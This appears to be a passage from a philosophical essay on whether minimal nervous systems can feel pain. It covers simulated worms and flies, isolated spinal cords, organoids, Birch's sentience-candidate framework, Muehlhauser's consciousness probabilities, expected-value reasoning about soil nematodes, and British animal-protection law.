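A simulation built from an animal's nervous system avoids most of the gaming problem, because it copies the animal's wiring and learns nothing from human descriptions of pain. *OpenWorm* describes a long-running project that joins a model of the nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated body moving through fluid or gel. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* uses a model of all 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses, but its test of crawling doesn't require a body to move. Researchers stimulate touch-sensitive cells and count the worm as crawling if the right motor neurons become active.

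Researchers have found it hard to show that the worm's particular wiring helps much when it is used in a computer. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, found that randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better than the real one on standard computing tasks. Worms did not evolve to do those tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the wiring serves a worm.

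In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and showed a virtual one walking to food, cleaning its antennae and eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited system. The simulated brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, but only a few of its output neurons affect the body. They send commands such as "turn" or "go forward" to separate controllers. The walking controllers, slightly modified from an existing fly model, imitate the way real flies walk. The company calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative" and says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

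Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington used deep learning to train a network based on the worm's wiring to control a fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike movement may not require any animal's wiring. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes an ordinary artificial network that learned to walk and fly like a fly, including its rapid turns.

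Two later projects used maps that include the nerve cord. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, call this cord analogous to the vertebrate spinal cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons without training them. Their simulated fly reached an average of 30 of 32 odour sources, against about 6 when they shuffled the connections. When they weakened certain synapses, as dopamine does in a living fly, it turned away from an odour it had previously approached.

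In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this system and found that the navigation came from a rule the programmers had written by hand. The rule slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger, and the simulated brain supplies only a single number that sets how much they slow. The fly did no better than a random walk when the rule was switched off. When the rule was on and the number was fixed, flies with intact, shuffled and damaged brains all reached 23 to 25 sources. The rebuild scored lower than the original overall, but it reproduced the large gap between intact and shuffled wiring. The learned avoidance also worked by changing the output that sets how much the legs slow, so it is also weaker evidence than it first appears.

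Muñoz Arias also ran wiring maps of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies to see what the wiring could do unaided. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. When the experimenter pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted, and this reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. The circuits for single legs could produce a rhythm in a simplified model. But the fly could not stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without added controllers.

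As of late 2026, a simulated fly's wiring produces reflexes and rhythms, similar to what a severed spinal cord can do. Its engineers supply much of the behaviour that makes it look like a whole animal. Muñoz Arias's fly also had no sensors for heat or injury, so the experiments did not test its response to harm.

The connection maps record which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but they leave out most of the chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond. This omission matters particularly for pain, because the motivational trade-off in *C. elegans* depends on serotonin, and a copy of the connections alone would lack that trade-off. Likewise, a severed spinal cord temporarily loses reflexes without the brainstem's chemicals, although its wiring below the cut is intact.

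Virtual flies became an internet craze in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's map. People had them play video games, and at least one person worried that someone was torturing them. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations he could examine did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. That is a good reason not to treat the games as evidence of feeling, but it doesn't prove that the simulated brains feel nothing.

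Whether a simulated copy of an animal has the same moral standing as the animal depends on why we gave the animal that standing. If the reason was what its nervous system does, a complete copy would have the same claim, but present copies are far from complete. Part of the case for worms and flies, however, was that they are alive and have an evolutionary history like ours, and neither is true of a simulation. So someone who gives a worm a 0.2 probability of sentience can consistently give even a good copy a lower one.

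### Does it have to be alive?

The indicator method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls this view computational functionalism and contrasts it with biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness needs a living, organic substrate. If biological naturalism is right, no program on an ordinary computer feels anything, however well it scores. Integrated information theory also counts against simulations being conscious, because it ties consciousness to how the computer's physical parts affect one another, and a chip that simulates a fly has nothing like a fly's wiring.

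Biological naturalists fairly point out that every being we know to be conscious is alive, and that scientists developed their theories of consciousness by studying living brains. Computation and living tissue always occur together in those brains, so the experiments cannot show that the computation would be enough for consciousness without the tissue. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs count as evidence in animals partly because we already assume they are living, evolved and embodied. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* accepts that functionalism allows for conscious machines in principle, but doubts that we can judge whether a particular machine is conscious.

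Tomasik answers that brain chemistry explains nothing about consciousness, and that a machine running the same algorithms would be just as puzzled about its own consciousness as we are. He is right that the appeal to biology is an incomplete explanation. But the machine's puzzlement doesn't settle whether it is conscious, because a biological naturalist would expect it to say the same things without feeling anything.

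Biological naturalism has its own version of the small network problem, as Herzog and colleagues briefly suggest. A few nerve cells in a dish are alive, and so is a severed spinal cord. The cord has working nociceptors, a blood supply and the same kinds of chemical signals as the brain, yet most people think it feels nothing. So being alive is not sufficient for feeling either, and a biological naturalist still has to say what a living brain has that a living cord lacks. If the difference is how the brain is organised, it is harder to explain why a machine with the same organisation would feel nothing.

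## Deciding how to treat minimal systems under uncertainty

Laboratories breed roundworms in huge numbers, surgeons operate on patients whose spinal cords may still respond to incisions, and biologists keep joining more kinds of neural tissue together. They all have to decide how to treat these systems without proof of what the systems feel. One approach is to consider the possibility of feeling only if there is enough evidence to take it seriously. Another is to multiply the probability of feeling, however small, by the number of individuals and the harm to each.

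### Birch's test

Birch takes the first approach in *The Edge of Sentience*. He starts from a duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, which he thinks every reasonable ethical outlook accepts. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if people fail to take proportionate steps to prevent it.

To apply this duty to doubtful cases, he introduces the idea of a sentience candidate. A system is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. The evidence doesn't have to make sentience probable, but it has to be positive, because everything would be a candidate if being unable to rule sentience out were enough.

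He also has a lower category, the investigation priority. A system belongs in it if it is not yet a candidate but further research could plausibly make it one, and if people already affect it in ways that might then call for precautions.

To decide which possibilities are realistic, Birch orders theories by how widespread sentience would be if they were true. The strictest theory in his realistic range requires brain mechanisms found only in primates. The most generous requires a midbrain or something with a similar function, such as an insect's central complex. He thinks everyone should take the theories in this range seriously when making practical decisions, whichever one they favour. The range excludes the view that a spinal cord can support sentience without a brainstem and the view that sentience requires language.

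Birch would have a panel of about 150 ordinary citizens decide what to do about a sentience candidate, with experts advising them on the facts. He thinks there is often no common scale for comparing, say, medical progress with the suffering of a new kind of being, so experts who recommend a policy are partly imposing their own values. The panel would ask whether a precaution is compatible with shared values, reduces the risk enough, goes no further than reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how we handle similar risks. It might decide to do nothing. If dust mites turned out to be candidates, for instance, there might be no proportionate way to help them.

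### Applying the test to four systems

Two of the verdicts in this table are Birch's own. The other two come from applying his test to cases he did not discuss.

| System | Verdict | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated spinal cord | Not a candidate | Birch |
| Pain-pathway assembloid | Not a candidate, but arguably an investigation priority | Application |
| Nematode worm | Investigation priority | Birch |
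| Program that learns to hold up one simulated leg | Neither | Application |

Birch groups the severed cord with tissue samples and single-celled organisms. He points out that courts do not take seriously the idea that brain-dead donors might still feel, and he is glad, because transplants save many lives. Saving lives is a good reason to want a settled rule, but it isn't evidence about whether the cord can feel.

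The cerebellum, which he also discusses, is better evidence. It has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, but people born without one can develop normally apart from problems with movement. A very large number of neurons can therefore help control the body without producing any experience that people would miss, so the cord's 200 million neurons are weaker evidence that it can feel pain.

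Birch sets aside the idea that the cord feels, though he doesn't claim to be certain that it feels nothing. He does so partly because there are too many very improbable theories, with very different practical implications, for a discussion that admitted them all to get anywhere. Like Huxley's legal maxim, this reasoning may help a committee reach a decision, but it doesn't make feeling in the cord any less probable.

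It is unclear whether the cord should be even an investigation priority. If a cord learned to hold the leg in whatever position brought a painkiller, that would be the best behavioural evidence so far, but it might not change Birch's verdict, because the range of theories he considers depends on brain structures and their equivalents. Björn Brembs and colleagues trained single nerve cells, removed from a sea slug, to fire more often after a reward signal. Birch concludes that learning this simple should not count as evidence of sentience at all.

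Pașca's team built their assembloid in 2025, after Birch's book was published. Its small size doesn't rule it out as a candidate for sentience, since Birch considers bees candidates, but it lacks the working brainstem that would make it one under his rule for organoids. Doctors declare an adult dead when the brainstem has permanently stopped working, even if some cortex survives, so it would be inconsistent to worry more about tissue in a dish. However, someone might one day connect an organoid to a living mouse brainstem. In one experiment that Birch describes, a cortical organoid grew connections into a piece of mouse spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. For organoids that become candidates, he suggests either banning that type or setting up a licensing system like the one for animal research.

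Birch classes the nematode as only an investigation priority because he still thinks, as he and his colleagues did in 2021, that its trade-offs are probably just one response inhibiting another. He is open to better evidence, and says there is no animal it would be absurd to regard as sentient. In the meantime, he would require any company that wanted to farm an animal in this category to get a licence and help pay for research into its welfare.

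The worm therefore ranks above the cord despite having far fewer neurons. This ranking is defensible because about 185 of the worm's neurons form a ring in its head that combines information from its senses and helps control the whole animal. We know the cord is not a midbrain, but nobody knows whether the worm's small brain could do what a midbrain does.

The closest case to the learning program that Birch considers is a complete computer copy of *C. elegans*. He says the copy would not be a candidate for sentience, because the worm itself isn't one. (Weir notes that OpenWorm, a project to build such a copy, is still unfinished after 15 years.) A program with two stored values has a much weaker claim. Birch is less comfortable about programs that deliberately include a minimal global workspace, which he thinks engineers could build soon and which raise the small network problem again. He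 calls the situation puzzling and says the theories may be at fault.

### Muehlhauser's probabilities

The second approach needs numerical estimates, and Muehlhauser (2017) supplied some in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation that wanted to know which animals its money should help. For each animal, he estimated the probability that it is conscious in the ordinary sense and the probability that it is conscious in some way he would care about morally. The second probability is usually higher because he suspected he would care about a slightly broader range of states.

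| | Neurons | Conscious | Conscious in a way he would care about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | 85% | 90% |
| Cow | about 10 billion | 75% | 80% |
| Chicken | about 221 million | 70% | 80% |
| Rainbow trout | about 12 million | 60% | 70% |
| Fruit fly | 120,000 | 10% | 25% |
| Gazami crab | about 100,000 | 7% | 20% |
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | none | under 5% | under 5% |

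Muehlhauser called these numbers "made-up". He consulted his intuitions first, then worked out what seemed to be influencing them: the animal's relatedness to us, the similarity of its brain to ours, the sophistication of its behaviour and its number of neurons. He did not know whether anyone should act on the results. Still, he found no good reason to draw a line between chickens and fish, so Open Philanthropy began looking for ways to improve fish welfare.

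He gave no figure for *C. elegans*, but found it hard to imagine how 302 neurons could produce consciousness. He also found it hard to justify a probability below 5 per cent for any creature with at least a hundred times as many. He was writing about whole animals, but a human spinal cord has nearly as many neurons as a chicken and comes from our own species. If we applied his four factors mechanically, the cord would do well on those two and badly on the others. Most people would give it a far lower probability than the chicken's 70 per cent, which suggests that the number of neurons matters much less than what they do.

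### A tiny probability and a vast population

To compare different groups, we can multiply three numbers:

expected importance = N × p × w

N is the number of individuals, p is the probability that each is sentient, and w is how much each one's welfare would matter, compared with a human's, if it were sentient.

Researchers estimate that the world's soil contains more than 10²⁰ nematodes. Suppose we think there is only a one-in-a-million chance that they are sentient, and that a sentient nematode would matter a ten-thousandth as much as a person. Multiplying these numbers gives 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10¹⁰, so soil nematodes would matter as much as ten billion people, more than are alive today. With the 0.2 probability from the earlier worm example, they would matter as much as two million billion people.

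Some people who work on animal welfare argue that the effects of farming on soil animals could outweigh its effects on everyone else. In an online discussion of *The conscious nematode*, a paper that examines possible signs of minimal consciousness in *C. elegans*, one writer calls for more research on the welfare of such animals. The writer is much more uncertain about the welfare of a sentient nematode than about whether nematodes are sentient.

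That seems right, and it is a serious problem for the calculation. If w is one in a hundred million rather than one in ten thousand, the nematodes matter as much as a million people rather than ten billion. No experiment so far has established which value to use. We also don't know whether a sentient nematode's life would be good or bad on balance, so even a large total doesn't tell us whether to want more nematodes or fewer. A critic of the research proposal said he could not conceive of a study that would settle whether such a life is good or bad.

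The same critic argued that putting nematodes ahead of everything else is so absurd that society would have to reject it. Whether worms suffer doesn't depend on whether we could accept the answer, so the objection is less convincing as an argument about worms than as a reason to doubt the method, or at least to doubt that we can safely put a guess into it.

### Should we ignore very small probabilities?

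A defender of the calculation can reply that we cannot avoid using probabilities. Muehlhauser points out that he already treats rocks differently from fish, and fish differently from people, so his decisions imply something like a probability for each. Refusing to write the number down doesn't make the decision any better. This reply is fair for fish, for which there is a good deal of evidence, but weaker for nematodes or spinal cords. Equally reasonable people could differ about those by a factor of a thousand, and when their estimates are multiplied by 10²⁰, the answer depends almost entirely on whose is used.

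We could keep tiny probabilities from dominating our decisions by ignoring any below a cut-off, such as one in ten thousand. The cut-off is arbitrary and, more awkwardly, the result depends on how we group the possibilities. Suppose there are ten kinds of minimal system, each with an independent one-in-twenty-thousand chance of feeling. If we considered each kind separately, we would ignore them all, but the chance that at least one of them feels is about one in two thousand, which is above the cut-off.

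Birch avoids this by requiring a certain kind of evidence instead of a certain probability. His threshold is also partly a matter of judgement, as he admits, but it is easier to debate because people can point to an experiment or a brain structure and ask whether it is enough. The drawback is that a system just below the threshold gets no precautions, however many such systems there are.

The calculation also applies to spinal cords. Suppose an isolated cord has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to feel pain, and that any cord that could feel pain alone also feels it inside a healthy body, separately from the person. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of such cords is eight million, not counting other vertebrates. An anaesthetist might have to numb the spinal cord in every operation, in case it suffers while the patient is unconscious. This would add some risk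 for the patient, who we know can suffer.

Few people would accept this. Anyone who rejects it but still puts nematodes first needs to explain why the two cases differ. They could argue that a worm is more likely to feel because it is a whole animal, but the nematode conclusion held even if the probability that worms feel was only one in a million, and it is hard to see why the probability for a cord should be lower. It would be more consistent not to act on either calculation until we have better reasons for the numbers.

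### Might minimal systems matter slightly?

So far, p has been the probability that a system feels, which assumes that it either does or doesn't. Muehlhauser suspects that consciousness has no sharp boundary. He compares it to life, which has borderline cases such as viruses, rather than to water, which has none. He also notes that being a moral patient could be a matter of degree. If so, a severed cord might be a borderline case of sentience and might deserve a very small amount of concern. Tomasik holds a view of this kind.

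Three claims are easy to confuse here. A cord might have a one per cent chance of being in ordinary pain. We might be certain that it is in pain, but only one per cent as intensely as a person. Or it might be a borderline case, to which the word "pain" only slightly applies. All three could give the same number in the formula, but they need different evidence. Research into what pain requires might show that the first claim is false. If the cord is a borderline case, research could not settle whether it is in pain, because there would be nothing further to discover.

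*Mind and Value*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, raises the possibility that if consciousness itself comes in degrees, the less conscious of two equally intense pains might matter less. It also raises the question of whether a honeybee's worst experiences might cover only a fraction of the human range. Muehlhauser guessed that insects and crabs, if conscious, might matter several orders of magnitude less than most mammals, but said this was only a hunch.

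The graded view fits the frog, whose abilities disappear gradually as the cut moves back through its brain. But sentience could have borderline cases and a spinal cord could still clearly lack it. Baldness has no exact cutoff either, yet a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald. Someone who wants to give the cord a little moral weight has to show that it is a borderline case.

The graded view doesn't solve the problem of large numbers either. If every nematode certainly matters by a tiny amount, we still have to multiply that amount by 10²⁰. The graded view may even make the problem worse, because it rules out the possibility that nematodes don't matter at all.

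### Moral status without feeling

This assumes that only sentient beings are moral patients, which some philosophers deny. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the debate, some think that consciousness is enough, even if no experience is pleasant or unpleasant. On that view, a spinal cord that felt only neutral pressure would be a moral patient, although it could not suffer. Others think that certain desires or kinds of agency can give a being moral status even if it has no experiences.

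Whether a cord qualifies depends on what counts as a desire. If a system desires any outcome it reliably acts to bring about, then the spinal frog wants the acid gone, since it can try another foot when the first one fails, and Grau's rat wants its leg out of the water. By the same standard, a thermostat wants the room to be warm, and the program with one simulated leg wants to avoid its penalty. According to the agenda, some existing AI systems may already have moral status on a sufficiently undemanding account of desire.

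Most people mean more than this by "desire." They expect a desire to combine with beliefs about how to get something, compete with other desires, and lead to different actions in different circumstances. Isolated cords show little of this in experiments, so they probably don't have desires on any account strict enough to exclude thermostats. A cord is even less like an agent, because it controls only part of a body and shows no sign of planning.

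Muehlhauser also lists less demanding criteria that people have proposed for moral status, including learning, memory and nociception. A cord meets all three, but these criteria are the hardest to defend because they would give moral status to anything that detects damage or stores information. Muehlhauser doubts he would care whether an unconscious fish got what it preferred, any more than he cares whether a chess program wins. Another proposed criterion is membership of a group, such as the human species. A severed human cord is living human tissue, but it is part of a human rather than a separate member of the species.

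Even if we gave the cord moral status because of its desires, it isn't clear that we would owe it much. Its only apparent goals are to keep a limb away from harm and perhaps to keep stepping. A paralysed patient already has good reasons to protect the limb, so a doctor would usually do the same thing for the patient as for the cord.

### What British law says

In Britain, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* governs experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Researchers need a licence for any procedure that may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle.

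The Act treats an animal as alive until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is destroyed. A frog whose brain has been completely destroyed is therefore legally dead, even if it still wipes acid off its leg, and the Act does not protect its spinal cord. Separate rules cover how the frog is killed. The definition is harder to apply to Pflüger's frogs, because he apparently removed the whole head. The heart of such a frog may keep beating, and the brain in the severed head has not been destroyed.

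Under the Act, a decerebrate animal that keeps its brainstem still counts as alive and remains protected. Researchers need a licence to decerebrate an animal for research, and when they decide whether a procedure may cause pain, they have to disregard the decerebration, just as they have to disregard an anaesthetic. But the Act also lists decerebration among the ways of making an animal insentient, which implies that these animals feel nothing. Merker would dispute that for any animal that keeps its midbrain.

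A rat with a severed spinal cord and an intact brain is clearly a protected animal under British law. A British laboratory that repeated Grau's experiment would need a licence for the operation alone, regardless of whether the cord below the cut can feel pain.

Protection also depends on age. Mammals, birds and reptiles are protected from two-thirds of the way through gestation or incubation, fish and amphibians from when they can feed independently, and cephalopods from hatching. The common octopus was the only protected invertebrate until 2013, when the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012) extended protection to all living cephalopods as part of aligning British law with a European directive. Ministers can add other invertebrates by order, but cephalopods are still the only ones covered, so a researcher can give a crab electric shocks without a licence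 under this Act.

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The government's original bill included only vertebrates, but ministers added the other two groups after the 2021 review by Birch and colleagues. The Act sets up a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might affect animals as sentient beings, and ministers must reply to Parliament. It does not make harming these animals an offence. Ministers can extend the Act by regulation to other invertebrates, which could one day include insects or even nematodes, but not to a severed spinal cord, because the Act covers only animals.
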